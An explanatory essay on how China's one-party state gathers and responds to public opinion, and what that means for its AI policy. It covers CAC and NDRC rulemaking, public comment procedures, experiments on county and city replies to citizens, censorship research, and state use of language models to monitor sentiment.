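# Responsive authoritarianism and public influence on Chinese AI policy

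## What is responsive authoritarianism, and who makes AI policy in China?

China's Communist Party governs without competitive national elections, so voters cannot remove the officials who write the country's rules on artificial intelligence. Those officials still collect complaints and publish draft rules for comment, and they sometimes change course afterwards. Political scientists use the term responsive authoritarianism for this kind of rule, in which officials don't face competitive elections but still gather public demands and meet some of them.

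Responsive authoritarianism is a puzzle because Chinese officials lack the usual reason for politicians to listen to the public, and for a long time they mostly didn't. Heurlin's *Responsive Authoritarianism in China*, a study of protests over land and housing, starts in the 1990s, when people who protested against the demolition of their homes rarely won anything and risked jail. By the early 2000s, local governments were often paying protesters to keep quiet. The central government also rewrote some of the policies that had prompted protests. For instance, it abolished official compensation rates for demolished city homes and ordered compensation at market value. Repression continued, and some groups, such as substitute teachers, got no new policy.

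Much of that evidence dates from before Xi Jinping took power in 2012. In a review also titled *Responsive Authoritarianism in China*, Qiaoan and Teets found early signs that the government had become less responsive under Xi. They also found forces inside and outside the political system that pushed it to be more responsive.

Responsiveness means that officials act because of what citizens say or what officials expect them to do. At the smallest scale, it concerns a single complaint. *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (Chen, Pan and Xu, 2016) found that about a third of county governments answered demands that citizens made online. Responsiveness can also affect enforcement, where the rule stays the same but officials apply it more strictly, apply it more leniently, or finally start applying it. Heurlin notes that petitions help here because the central government can learn from them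 where local officials are carrying out a policy badly. Responsiveness can also change national policy, as it did with compensation for demolished homes. Evidence of responsiveness at one level is weak evidence of it at another, since a county can answer every letter about unpaid wages without any change in labour law.

Writers on China can also easily mistake the government listening to the public for the public getting the policy it wanted. The government hears a concern when an official reads a report on public anger, and it responds in words if a reassuring editorial follows, but neither is a change of policy.

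Consultation is different again, because the state asks for opinions. In Chinese rulemaking it mainly takes the form of public comment, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and invites written opinions before finalising it. *Public Consultation and Policy Change in China's Cyber Governance* (Brussee, 2026) examines how this works at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator that drafted most of the country's AI rules. People can write to the CAC by email or post, and for legislative documents they can also use a Ministry of Justice website. There is no regular procedure for discussing a comment with the person who sent it. An agency that ignores the comments it receives has consulted the public without being responsive.

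In deliberation, officials and citizens reach a decision together by exchanging arguments. In *Authoritarian Deliberation in China*, He and Warren (2017) use a slightly looser definition, which requires only that people influence the decision by persuasion, even if rulers keep the final say. They found a good deal of deliberation by that standard. Since 2005, for example, the city of Wenling has brought together a near-random selection of residents to discuss the local budget. But political elites choose the topics, most of the forums are local, and the CAC's comment procedure includes nothing like them.

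### The bodies that make AI policy

The Party leadership sets the general direction of AI policy. Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025) argue in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* that neither Xi nor the Party seems to intervene in the specifics, which they think depend mostly on technical, economic and social considerations. This may understate the Party's influence, because the officials who fill in the details are typically Party members and the CAC is functionally a Party institution under the Central Propaganda Department. The CAC issues regulations under a second identity as a state body, and Brussee points out that it publishes no inventory of its responsibilities or internal structure.

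Below the leadership sits the State Council, China's cabinet. Its AI documents are mostly strategic plans. The best known, the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017, set the goal of making China a global leader in AI by 2030 and left the concrete measures to others. Those others are the ministries:

- The CAC regulates online content, and through it algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy and now also coordinates AI policy.
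- The Ministry of Science and Technology oversees AI research and set up an expert committee on AI governance in 2019.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology looks after industrial and commercial uses, and co-signs many of the CAC's rules.
- The Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security handles employment, and in January 2026 it promised policy documents on AI and jobs.

Qiao-Franco and van Beek describe the science and industry ministries as generally lenient towards AI and the CAC as favouring stricter control. Such splits matter for public influence because a complaint probably has more effect when a ministry has its own reason to support it. Heurlin found a similar split in land policy, where the Ministry of Land Resources supported changes and the Ministry of Railroads opposed them.

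China's legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), passes most laws through its Standing Committee (NPCSC), but it has done little on AI so far. The State Council's work plans for 2023 and 2024 both proposed sending the legislature a draft AI law, but Qiao-Franco and van Beek report that the law became a lower priority than economic problems. According to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), China still had no dedicated national AI law in early November 2026, though an NDRC official had just told reporters that the government would speed up work on a comprehensive one.

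### How the balance moved towards the NDRC

The NDRC, an economic planner, was a slightly odd choice to make that announcement, since it had barely figured in AI policy a few years earlier. According to a 2025 history by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, the Ministry of Science and Technology led AI policy from 2017 to early 2020, a period of heavy investment and few rules. The CAC then took over and wrote binding rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, and on deepfakes, which took effect in January 2023. China's leaders were confident in the country's AI at the time and thought it could withstand the controls.

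ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, upset that judgement. Chinese companies suddenly seemed to be lagging, American export controls threatened their chip supply, and the economy was weak. In April 2023 the CAC published a very strict draft of rules for generative AI services. The final version, the Interim Measures of July 2023, was much softer. It also listed the NDRC second, after the CAC and ahead of five other agencies. The Carnegie Endowment considers this placement significant because the order of signatures on major regulations is one measure of a ministry's influence and affects budgets and careers.

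The rest of the evidence is more informal. Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie researcher who regularly talks to people in China's AI policy community, says in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that top leaders made the NDRC the coordinator of AI policy, probably in the second half of 2023. He says they did not want to leave AI mainly to a content regulator. They never announced the decision. Sheehan is unsure whether the NDRC coordinates policy itself or leads a small committee of agencies, and he tells readers to treat his account with considerable caution.

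Recent events favour Sheehan's version over that of Qiao-Franco and van Beek, who in April 2025 listed the NDRC only among the "other key ministries" and expected the science and industry ministries to gain ground. The NDRC has since taken too prominent a public role in AI policy to be a minor player. In July 2026 an NDRC spokesperson called for faster work on the AI law and for a response to AI's effects on employment, as reported in 信報財經新聞's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. NDRC officials also presented the 2026 to 2030 plans for AI Plus, the national programme for spreading AI through the economy, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026).

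Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, still describes the CAC as the lead author and enforcer of China's binding AI rules. But the CAC now has to share AI policymaking with an agency concerned with growth and employment. At least in principle, that gives citizens who fear losing their jobs to AI more reason for hope than a content regulator working alone would.

### Which documents the public can comment on

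Chinese AI policy documents differ in legal force and in whether the public gets to see a draft. NPC Observer's *Unpacking Proposed Changes to the State Council's Regulation-Making Procedures* explains the upper end of the hierarchy. Laws rank above administrative regulations, which the State Council issues by an order signed by the Premier. Individual agencies issue departmental rules, such as the Interim Measures. Policy guidelines and technical standards rank lower.

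| Document | Who issues it | Is public comment required? |
|---|---|---|
| Law | NPC or NPCSC | Yes |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Yes, for 30 days |
| Departmental rule | Ministries and agencies, including the CAC | Yes, for 30 days |
| Policy guideline or plan | State Council, ministries | The 30-day duty does not apply |
| Technical standard | Standards bodies | The 30-day duty does not apply |

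Brussee writes that the authorities now require consultation for all legislative documents, which covers the top three rows. For laws, the NPCSC posts bills online. NPC Observer (2023) recorded one typical round, in which the NPCSC took comments on five bills for about 30 days, until the end of September 2023.

The requirements for public comment are less clear lower in the hierarchy. Chinese officials use the term "administrative normative documents" for a class that ranks between departmental rules and ordinary policy documents. The State Council requires public comment on these documents only for "major" administrative decisions, but the CAC has routinely invited it since 2019. The CAC never invites comment on its policy documents. Technical standards are formally non-binding guidelines, but companies use them to work out how to comply with the rules. Scholars and technology companies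 sit on the committees that draft these standards, which gives them a channel for influence that ordinary citizens lack.

Citizens can comment on how a chatbot company should label its output, because departmental rules cover labeling. But the 30-day comment requirement does not apply to strategic plans like AI Plus, which address whether China should push AI into every industry as fast as it can.

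Public attention may also affect which rules get written. Lexis China's *MOJ Invites Input on Regulations on Procedures for the Formulation of Administrative Regulations* describes a Justice Ministry draft that would give priority to proposed regulations that attract significant public attention. Under the same draft, agencies would have to focus on the major decisions of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, so the public would mostly be helping to rank items chosen by Party and state leaders.

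### Why a match between opinion and policy proves little

If people in China grow worried about AI and jobs, and a ministry announces measures on AI and jobs some months later, public concern may have caused the measures, but the same sequence could also happen for several other reasons. Heurlin complained that research on Chinese protest had largely inferred this kind of causal link instead of demonstrating it, and it is easy to do the same with AI.

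Leaders may share the public's worry about AI for their own reasons. Xi told the Politburo in 2018, four years before ChatGPT appeared, that China should study and prevent the potential risks of AI. Sheehan reports that fear about jobs has risen within about two years among ordinary people, policy experts and, as far as anyone can tell, senior officials. Because these groups became worried at roughly the same time, it is hard to tell which of them influenced the others.

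Leaders may also act early to prevent trouble. Heurlin thinks the purpose of responsiveness is to strengthen the state and keep a revolutionary opposition from forming. Acting early still counts as responsiveness because officials are reacting to what they expect citizens to do, so people can have influence without having said anything. But this influence is limited, because an official who mainly wants to avoid unrest might be just as satisfied with censorship or a reassuring article as with a new policy, if either would prevent it.

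Public opinion may also follow the state's position instead of influencing it. Officials try to shape what the public says and feels through opinion guidance, which combines propaganda, media instructions and censorship. Sheehan describes a series of state-media commentaries in early 2026 that told readers AI was not stealing their livelihoods and that anxiety about technology must be "controllable". If a later survey finds the public relaxed about AI and the government keen on it, the commentaries may be part of the reason. Sheehan's evidence covers what the papers printed, but does not show whether it changed readers' beliefs.

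Companies may also influence policy. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Baidu, which had just launched a chatbot, quietly lobbied for softer generative AI rules in 2023, while scholars publicly argued for changes. Companies, including foreign ones, can also take part in public comment. The CAC does not publish the comments it receives, as Brussee notes, so outsiders can't check how many came from citizens or what those citizens wanted.

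Finally, a weak economy can change public opinion and policy at the same time. The Carnegie Endowment says Beijing loosens its control of AI when growth is poor and Chinese technology seems to lag, and tightens it when both look strong. Growth fell to 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment hit 21.3% in June 2023. Such conditions worry both job-seekers and planners. Public pressure still played some part, since Carnegie also says the protests against Covid lockdowns in late 2022 made economic recovery more urgent.

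Crediting the public with a policy requires evidence that its concern both reached officials before they decided and changed what they did. The deepfake rules are a good case, but the evidence is stronger on the first point than on the second. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), face-swap videos caught the Chinese public's attention and led regulators to consider the threat of deepfakes, and the issue worked its way through the bureaucracy between 2017 and 2020. The Party also had its own motive, since convincing fakes threatened its control of information, and the resulting rules required real-name registration for deepfake services. Public attention may well explain why regulators took up deepfakes when they did, but it explains much less about what they decided, since it seems unlikely that many viewers of face-swap videos were asking for real-name registration.

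## Why would a government without competitive elections respond to the public?

Chinese officials' reasons for responding to the public affect which concerns they act on. An official who fears protests will pay most attention to people who might protest, while one who wants to know what is going wrong may also read a polite letter from someone acting alone. Researchers have proposed four main explanations for why officials respond.

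The best-known reason is fear of collective action, such as protests and strikes. Unrest can ruin a local official's chances of promotion. Chen and colleagues, who ran the experiment on county governments, note that even officials who have given up on promotion may dislike unrest. Protests can drive away the investment that corrupt officials profit from, and they make the ordinary work of government harder.

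Pressure from superiors is another explanation. Higher officials appoint and promote lower ones but struggle to find out how they behave, and complaints from citizens help inform them. A county official may therefore answer a letter mainly to stop the sender from complaining to the provincial government.

Martin Dimitrov, a political scientist at Tulane University, emphasises rulers' need for information. Rulers whose subjects are afraid to speak frankly can't tell how unpopular they are, a problem known as the dictator's dilemma. In an interview with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2023), Dimitrov argued that complaints help to solve it, because people who ask for unpaid wages or housing have no reason to lie about what they want. People under surveillance often know they are being watched and may pretend to be happier than they are. But citizens only complain if they think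 it might work, so a government that wants complaints to keep coming has to act on some of them. Dimitrov found in Eastern European archives that complaints fell as the communist governments approached collapse in 1989, and that insiders read the fall as a loss of trust. According to his book *Dictatorship and Information* (2023), only some regimes manage to get people to volunteer information, which rulers need to deal with discontent before it breaks out.

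Dimitar Gueorguiev argues in *Retrofitting Leninism: Participation without Democracy in China* (2021) that the Party invites public participation because it helps leaders supervise officials and plan policy, and that participation can therefore strengthen the Party's control.

The last explanation is performance legitimacy. *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (Scanlon, 2026) describes it as a tacit bargain in which citizens accept one-party rule in return for rising living standards and economic opportunity. According to *Listening and Learning* (Teets, 2024), Xi also treats responsiveness as a key to the Party's legitimacy, and he told the Party Congress in 2017 that he wanted a "responsive government".

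Legitimacy is the hardest of the four to test, since it could explain a response to almost any popular demand. It is also unclear whether visible responsiveness earns much gratitude. Wei, Yao and Zhang's *Authoritarian responsiveness and political attitudes during COVID-19* studied a government initiative that let people post requests for medical help on social media. Showing real posts to survey respondents did not improve their ratings of the government, perhaps because requests for hospital beds also reminded them that beds were scarce.

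The explanations overlap. A county official may fear a protest because provincial leaders would hear of it, so watching officials respond doesn't reveal their motives. Researchers can get better evidence of those motives by changing one line of a letter to officials and seeing whether more of them reply.

### What makes a county government reply

Chen and colleagues did this on a national scale. They wrote to county governments posing as an unemployed man whose wife had also lost her job. He had a sick mother and school fees to pay for his son. His residential committee had told him he did not qualify for dibao, a cash benefit for households with incomes below a locally set level. He asked the county to help his family get it.

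The researchers found web forums for 2,227 of China's 2,869 counties and managed to post on 2,103 of them. They sent each of these counties one of four versions of the letter, chosen at random. The basic version, which went to 519 counties, contained only the story and the request. In 525 counties the man added that people around him were in the same position, and that if the county couldn't help they would "try to figure out what we can do together". In 531 he said he would have to report the problem to higher officials. In the remaining 528 he described himself as a long-standing Party member who had always followed its leadership. The researchers checked for answers after 10 and 20 working days and counted any reply that was not automated.

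| Version of the letter | Counties that replied | Counties that replied publicly | Share of replies that were public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic request | 32% | 21% | 66% |
| Threat of collective action | 42% | 32% | 76% |
| Threat to tell superiors | 40% | 26% | 64% |
| Claim of Party loyalty | 36% | 25% | 70% |

The threat of collective action raised the reply rate by 10 percentage points, and the threat to tell superiors raised it by 8. The effects are too close to rank, so the experiment supports both explanations without showing which matters more. Claiming Party loyalty added 4 points, which could easily be chance, though it did help in counties with active forums. Officials apparently don't treat loyal Party members as insiders if they have to use a public web form.

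The collective action threat was also very mild. It didn't mention protest, and most people who gave feedback on the design thought it was too weak to have any effect. It worked anyway, which suggests county officials are quite nervous about people acting together.

The two threats differed more in their effect on whether officials replied publicly on the forum or only to the man who wrote. The collective action threat raised the rate of public replies by almost 11 percentage points. The threat to tell superiors raised it by about 5, an effect that was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for differences between counties. Chen and colleagues suggest that when several people share a grievance, a public answer is the easiest way to reach them all, whereas an official worried about a superior would rather settle the matter quietly. This explanation is plausible, but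 they hadn't predicted the pattern before seeing the data.

Threats also made detailed answers more common. Of all 2,869 counties, including those the researchers couldn't reach, 12.7% gave detailed guidance in answer to the basic letter. The figure rose to 18.6% with the collective action threat and 16.9% with the threat to tell superiors. But the threat to tell superiors also produced more brush-offs, such as a complaint that the letter had left out the man's address.

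The experiment measured whether officials wrote back. It could not show whether a county would have paid anyone, because the family was fictional.

### Replies to people who threaten nothing

Fear of protest doesn't obviously explain why about a third of counties replied to a man who had threatened nothing. Distelhorst and Hou (2017) studied such replies in *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule*. Between July 2012 and August 2013, they sent 1,225 letters to the "Mayor's Mailbox", an online service that residents use to write to their city government. The supposed writers were unemployed people, migrant workers, recent graduates and entrepreneurs, who asked about poverty relief, the minimum wage, business taxes and how to start a company.

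City governments sent helpful answers to 43% of the letters. Migrant workers got them 46.2% of the time and graduates 45.2%, so officials do not seem to have favoured people of higher status. They also did not favour people who looked like potential protesters, since graduates who asked about registering a company were about as likely as anyone else to get a helpful answer.

Distelhorst and Hou explain the government's responsiveness with a simple model based on its need for information. A citizen writes if the likely benefit is worth the time it takes. The government learns from the letter about failing policies, bad officials or local disputes. If it ignores the letter, the citizen expects less from writing again and may stop, and the government loses that source of information. Where many people need help, the government loses more information by providing bad service, so it has a stronger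 reason to provide good service.

The model predicts better service where more people need something from officials, and Distelhorst and Hou found roughly that. Cities were more helpful if farming made up a smaller share of their economy, which the researchers take as a sign that residents depend more on public bureaucracies. Cities with more strikes were also more helpful. Richer city governments were no more helpful than poorer ones once the researchers accounted for the other differences.

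The result on strikes fits the fear explanation just as well. A city government that has recently faced strikes may be nervous about everyone, and so answer even the graduate. Distelhorst and Hou accept this possibility but note that it would not explain why cities with less farming did better. The cities they compare also differ in many ways, so neither pattern proves a cause. The safest reading is that fear of protest increases responsiveness, but that officials answer many letters without it.

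Both research teams compared their reply rates with those of American politicians, and the comparison has since entered the debate on AI. Scanlon calls Chinese local governments "surprisingly responsive", citing a reply rate of 36%, against 22% in the United States. Pan and Xu, in *Exploring Why Authoritarian Regimes Are Responsive to Ordinary Citizens*, give rates of about 20% for US state legislators and 40% for members of Congress on certain issues. But Distelhorst and Hou collected American results ranging from 19%, when researchers asked state legislators for their position on immigration, to 78%, when they asked election officials about voter identification. The type of question seems to matter at least as much as the country. A Chinese city government also has a large bureaucracy to answer its mail, unlike a US state legislator.

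### Which complaints censors leave online

Deleting public complaints stops them from spreading and possibly leading to protest, but it also deprives officials of information they need. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts examined how censors handle this conflict. They collected posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could remove them, and checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. Censors removed about 13% of posts, usually within a day.

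King and colleagues followed 85 topics and found 87 sudden bursts of discussion, each of which they traced to a real event. They compared the share of posts that censors deleted during each burst with the share deleted on the same topic at other times. The share was 27 percentage points higher on average when the event involved collective action, 1 point lower when it involved government policy, and 4 points lower for other news. People could complain about food prices or a rise in electricity prices, and censors were no more likely to delete harsh criticism of the government than praise.

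Some of the heaviest censorship had nothing to do with criticism. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a false rumour that iodised salt protected against radiation set off panic buying in Zhejiang province, and censors removed many of the posts about it. They also deleted every post on a local website that supported an environmental campaigner, even though the central government supported the same campaigner. King and colleagues think the reason was the campaigner's record of organising people. (Censors did make an exception for criticism of censors, which they deleted eagerly.)

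King and colleagues could not measure self-censorship, keyword blocking or the effect of arrests, all of which would make the internet less free than it appears from their numbers. But they got the same result on deletions in a randomised experiment, *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (2014).

Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) raised the main challenge to this work in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*. They noticed that a significant portion of the posts dated from official consultation campaigns, when the government was asking for criticism of its proposals. If censors spare criticism that the government has invited and delete criticism that it hasn't, mixing the two would make them look more tolerant than they are. After reanalysing the data and studying leaked and published instructions to censors, they concluded that only a more cautious version of the original claim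 holds up. Other researchers, whose work is reviewed in *Dilemma of Criticism*, think the Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy.

If the pattern still holds, an online post complaining about losing work to AI is more likely to stay up than one calling on drivers to gather outside a robotaxi depot. Officials could then read and count the complaints, while the people complaining would find it hard to organise. This is an extrapolation from posts written in 2011, before Xi took power and long before ChatGPT.

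### Has responsiveness weakened under Xi?

The letters to mayors and counties are also old, dating from roughly 2012 to 2014, around the start of Xi's rule. Later work is more pessimistic.

*Mechanical Responsiveness* (Hu, Gong and Zhao, 2025) draws on 861 online petitions from 2022 to 2024 in one urban district of about 1.12 million people, and on interviews with 28 petition officials and 22 petitioners. Residents of the district "order" solutions to their problems through an app modelled on food delivery. Officials must reply within seven days or face discipline, and their superiors grade them on speed, reply rates and public satisfaction.

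Officials completed 91% of environmental complaints but fully resolved only 32.4%. One official explained that completing a case usually just means telling the petitioner the outcome. Simple requests, such as clearing rubbish from a riverbank, often succeeded. When residents asked the government to dismantle chemical plants giving off toxic gas, it replied that a rural housing project was on hold and thanked them for their support.

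Hu and colleagues call this mechanical responsiveness. Officials produce whatever their superiors measure, which in this case is replies. This supports the explanation based on pressure from above, but the replies don't do citizens much good. It also makes the older experiments harder to repeat, because Chen and colleagues counted replies, and sending the dibao letter again today might well get a higher reply rate without leaving the family any better off.

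This is only one district, but it is probably not unusually bad, since other areas have copied its system. The published petitions may make it look better than it is, because officials leave out sensitive cases and those closely related to collective action. Collective complaints could still get results. In June 2023, more than 30 migrant workers petitioned over wages their employer owed to more than 130 people. Petition officials, police, mediators and judges got involved to prevent a larger dispute, and by early July the employer had agreed to pay within ten days.

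Dimitrov thinks responsiveness has declined across the country. In an interview with Marquis, *Martin Dimitrov on 'Dictatorship and Information'*, he said that the rate of petitioning keeps falling even though people can now petition from their phones, and concluded that citizens no longer expect much from it. That inference is reasonable, but some citizens may have moved to other channels, such as city hotlines.

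Dimitrov and a former student, Zhu Zhang, also analysed 65,000 protests from 2013 to 2016. Police turned up at most of them, and officials very rarely negotiated or compromised. This complicates the finding about threats, because a vague hint of collective action may get a citizen a reply, but an actual protest is more likely to bring the police.

According to Teets, the government under Xi has expanded public comment but now prefers to hear from invited experts and from individuals writing separately. It has become warier of conferences and media campaigns, in which people work out a shared position. Together, these studies suggest that officials now answer faster but offer less, although none measured the same thing before and after Xi took power.

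### From a county website to national AI policy

Nobody in these experiments asked a government to change a policy. Chen and colleagues chose dibao partly because it was an existing national programme that every county had to run. A worker who lost a job to AI and applied for dibao would be in much the same position as the man in their letter, but one who wanted limits on automation would be asking for something that a county probably can't grant. The experiment did not test how Beijing would react to such a request. Distelhorst and Hou likewise state that they cannot tell from their letters whether the Mayor's Mailbox ever changes public policy.

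Jiang, Meng and Zhang (2019), in *From Internet to Social Safety Net*, analysed more than 900,000 petitions on a major online platform, many about the problems of poorer people. They found that more petitions led local governments to emphasise social welfare and extend a low-income benefit to more people. This was a change in policy, but a local one within an existing programme.

There is also good evidence that public appeals improve enforcement. *Citizen Participation and Government Accountability* describes a national experiment in which citizens reported companies that had broken pollution limits. When they appealed to the regulator publicly on social media, the companies' later violations fell by 60%. Air pollution emissions fell by 12.4% and water pollution emissions by 3.8%. Private appeals had much less effect. Public appeals could plausibly work for AI too when a company breaks an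 existing rule, for example by failing to label AI-generated videos. They would not help people who think the rule itself is too weak.

*Policy responsiveness and its administrative organisation in China*, in Policy & Politics, reports that local policy responds more to public opinion when the agency handling it has political authority and shares citizens' interests. The NDRC has the authority, but its interests only partly match those of workers who fear for their jobs, because it also promotes AI Plus.

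The most direct evidence on what officials would do with a policy suggestion comes from a survey of 1,377 provincial and city leaders. *Conditional Receptivity to Citizen Participation* (Meng, Pan and Yang, 2017) tested how willing these leaders were to use citizens' suggestions in making policy. They were about as receptive to suggestions from the internet as to those from formal channels. When they perceived hostility between citizens and the state, they became less receptive to suggestions from the internet, but their receptivity to formal channels did not change. Online anger about AI might therefore influence officials less if it turned against the government than if it stayed focused on employers. However, leaders who say they are willing to use suggestions may not do so, and the leaders surveyed did not run national ministries. Studies of public comment, such as *Notice the comment?*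 (Balla, Wan and colleagues, 2025), examine policymaking more directly.

Of the four explanations, pressure from superiors applies least well to national policy. A citizen can threaten to report a county to the province, but can't report the Party leadership to anyone. Ministries do have superiors, but those superiors decided to spread AI through the economy.

Fear of collective action applies better to AI policy. If this fear is what moves Chinese leaders, they have much more reason to act on job losses than on catastrophic AI risk. Taxi drivers or couriers who lose work to machines know one another and share a grievance, and they can stop working or block a road. People who worry that humans might lose control of AI are scattered, and most of them have no immediate loss to protest about. Even if leaders do respond to job losses, they might prefer to compensate the workers or police the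 protests instead of slowing the technology.

Leaders need information, so they have a reason to hear about both concerns, since a worry can be worth knowing about even if nobody would protest over it. But leaders who know about discontent may be unable to do much about it. Dimitrov gives the example of Bulgaria in the 1980s, where the leaders knew in great detail how unpopular they were. The economy was failing, so they couldn't afford the benefits that might have calmed people down, and the regime fell.

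Concern for performance legitimacy could lead the government to either slow or speed up AI adoption. Scanlon argues that the commitment to stable employment may slow the spread of AI in China, which seems right if citizens would find mass layoffs hardest to forgive. But citizens also expect growth, and Chinese leaders see AI as a way to keep the economy growing while the working-age population shrinks. A leader worried about legitimacy could respond to the same anxious public by rolling out AI faster, with some retraining and unemployment insurance for the people it displaces.

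## How does the Chinese state find out what people think about AI?

Chinese officials learn about public worries over AI mostly by reading what people say online or paying others to read it for them. They are looking for yuqing, which is usually translated as "public opinion". In ChinaFile's *Message Control*, Perry Link, a scholar of Chinese literature, defines it more narrowly as what the masses express about things that matter to their rulers. Public opinion monitoring means tracking yuqing and reporting it to officials.

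The China Media Project (2025), which studies Chinese media, traces the monitoring industry to a 2007 scandal. Parents searching for their missing children exposed a brick kiln complex in Shanxi province where more than 400 migrant workers, including children, lived in slave-like conditions. Anger spread online faster than officials could contain it. By 2008, state media, universities and private companies were setting up centres to spot the next wave of anger early. A system built for that purpose is good at detecting trouble, but it won't necessarily measure what most people think.

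### How a post reaches an official's desk

Fei Zhaojun, a programmer in Beijing, was laid off along with about 160 colleagues two weeks after Fei's boss asked whether AI could soon replace human coders (Chan and Fu, *Workers in China worry over being replaced*, 2026). Suppose one of those colleagues complained about the layoffs on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. There is no public record of a real complaint about AI moving through the monitoring system, but government procurement notices show roughly what would happen to this one.

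ChinaFile analysed about 3,100 such notices from 2007 to 2020. They describe what officials wanted to buy, which may be better than what they got. ChinaFile's *Methodology* explains that the researchers could not report first-hand in China to check.

Monitoring software would probably pick up the post within minutes. Police in Zherong county, in Fujian province, wanted software that collected new posts from the sites they watched in under a minute, or three minutes at most. Tibet's high court asked for coverage of at least 30,000 websites and 3,000 forums.

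The software would then sort the post by topic and judge whether it was negative. In 2017 the propaganda department of Fuzhou, a coastal city, listed the topics it cared about, including accidents, demonstrations, attacks on Party committees, and people's opinions of the city's policies. One buyer wanted automatic warnings when a post was spreading quickly, contained certain keywords, or came from an influential user. It also wanted warnings about websites with a history of trouble and extra monitoring around sensitive anniversaries. An unknown programmer's complaint would probably get no further than a database if it were reposted a dozen times, but it could set off an alert if thousands of people shared it.

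Analysts check what the software finds and write it up. Beijing's traffic police wanted at least three analysts to provide round-the-clock coverage and expected 10 to 15 bulletins a day on "sensitive" public opinion. Urgent warnings go out by phone or messaging app, and many agencies also want daily, weekly and monthly reports.

The reports can include advice. In February 2020, a contractor called Warming High-Tech drafted a report for "relevant central authorities" within hours of the death of Li Wenliang, a Wuhan doctor whom police had punished for warning people about Covid. The company recommended more support for the worst-hit regions and a prompt response to people's demands. It also advised officials to praise Li's contribution and to shut down rumours and malicious posts from "foreign forces". Officials could follow the advice on policy, messaging or censorship without following the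 rest.

Officials who read about the programmer's complaint would have similar options. They could reply publicly or ask the labour bureau to look into the case. They could also send instructions to the media, as the CAC did in January 2020 when it ordered news sites to use only government-published material on the Covid outbreak (The China Project, *More than just censorship*). Or they could post enough friendlier comments to make the complaint hard to find. In an extreme case, Beijing's high court sought 10,000 Weibo accounts and software that could publish 5,000 posts an hour.

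Deletion is another option, but most agencies can't delete posts themselves. The State Taxation Administration told bidders in 2017 that they would have to collect links to very negative posts so it could ask the central internet authorities to remove them.

### Who does the monitoring

In 2016 the State Council told government bodies at every level to monitor public opinion about their work and respond to it. Courts, hospitals, tax offices and universities now routinely buy monitoring services, according to *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg 2026). Propaganda departments and their news centres were the most common buyers in ChinaFile's notices, followed by the police. Local branches of the CAC use the software too. In 2017, for example, the propaganda department of Jiayuguan, a city in Gansu province, sought to buy it for the local CAC office because staff could no longer keep up with the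 number of websites.

Hou (2018) found more than 900 companies that offered internet surveillance services or owned surveillance software. *How the CCP Outsources Surveillance* (Ong, 2026) puts the industry's annual revenue at hundreds of millions of dollars. The state hires companies because it lacks the technical skill to do the work itself, according to *Outsourcing Surveillance* (Ong, Nie and Lee, 2026), which draws on more than 3,000 procurement documents and interviews with a dozen insiders.

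Many of the sellers of public opinion monitoring belong to state media. The best known is the monitoring unit of People's Daily Online, the website of the Party's main newspaper. By 2013, People's Daily Online was about to pass 100 million yuan (roughly $16 million) in revenue from monitoring and related business. Since 2013 the unit has also trained analysts together with a centre run by the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security, which now has to deal with AI and jobs. A company owned by Xinhua, the state news agency, also sells monitoring. Its customers get an internal channel that local officials can use to report "major public opinion incidents" directly to the central authorities.

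Most agencies watch for mentions of themselves. About 40 Party and state offices in Beijing alone sought their own monitoring systems. Christian Göbel, who studies Chinese local government at the University of Vienna, has found that offices rarely share data, partly because their staff compete for promotions.

This arrangement probably works better for complaints about a hospital than for complaints about AI, because no single office has to answer for AI in general. A laid-off programmer is angry at an employer. A labour bureau would notice if people blamed it, and a propaganda department would notice if the anger spread. Posts about catastrophic AI risk seem even easier to miss, since they may not blame any Chinese official.

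It is unclear how often officials get reports on public opinion about AI, because no monitoring report or procurement notice specifically on that subject seems to have been published. But some agencies involved in AI policy buy public opinion monitoring. One of the procurement records Ohlberg cites, from May 2025, is on the website of Fujian's development and reform commission, the provincial counterpart of the NDRC.

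### What language models have changed

There is more evidence of the state using AI to monitor opinion than of it monitoring opinion about AI. The China Media Project examined part of a huge dataset left on an unsecured server linked to Baidu. The dataset paired each article, most of them from 2024, with an instruction telling a language model to act as a "meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management" and to put the article into one of 38 categories, for use in public opinion monitoring services.

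The three top-priority categories were military news, current affairs and "social developments". The last covers social problems, emergencies and "livelihood contradictions", so it would probably include articles about AI layoffs. The model sorted articles by subject regardless of their reliability, and it inconsistently placed articles about officials sentenced for corruption in two categories. The China Media Project could not confirm that Baidu had created the dataset, or find out whether regulators had required the categories.

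Language models should still work better than keyword lists. If someone writes about losing a job to a machine without using the term AI, a keyword search would miss the post, but a model that reads the whole post would probably catch it.

The government is encouraging agencies to use language models for this work. The *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), published jointly by the CAC and the NDRC in October 2025, suggest that departments use them to sort and rank incoming calls and work orders, analyse public reactions to emergencies, and assess whether policies are working, based partly on public feedback and satisfaction. The last of these would connect public opinion to policy more directly than an alert about an angry post does, but it was only one item on a list of uses that departments might explore.

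Some cities had started earlier, including Zhuhai in southern China, which introduced a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek for government and hotline services in February 2025, according to SMM's *Zhuhai Launches DeepSeek Large Model for Government Affairs and Hotline Services* (2025). The Human Rights Foundation notes that the state is also developing and testing models that analyse public sentiment in minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan.

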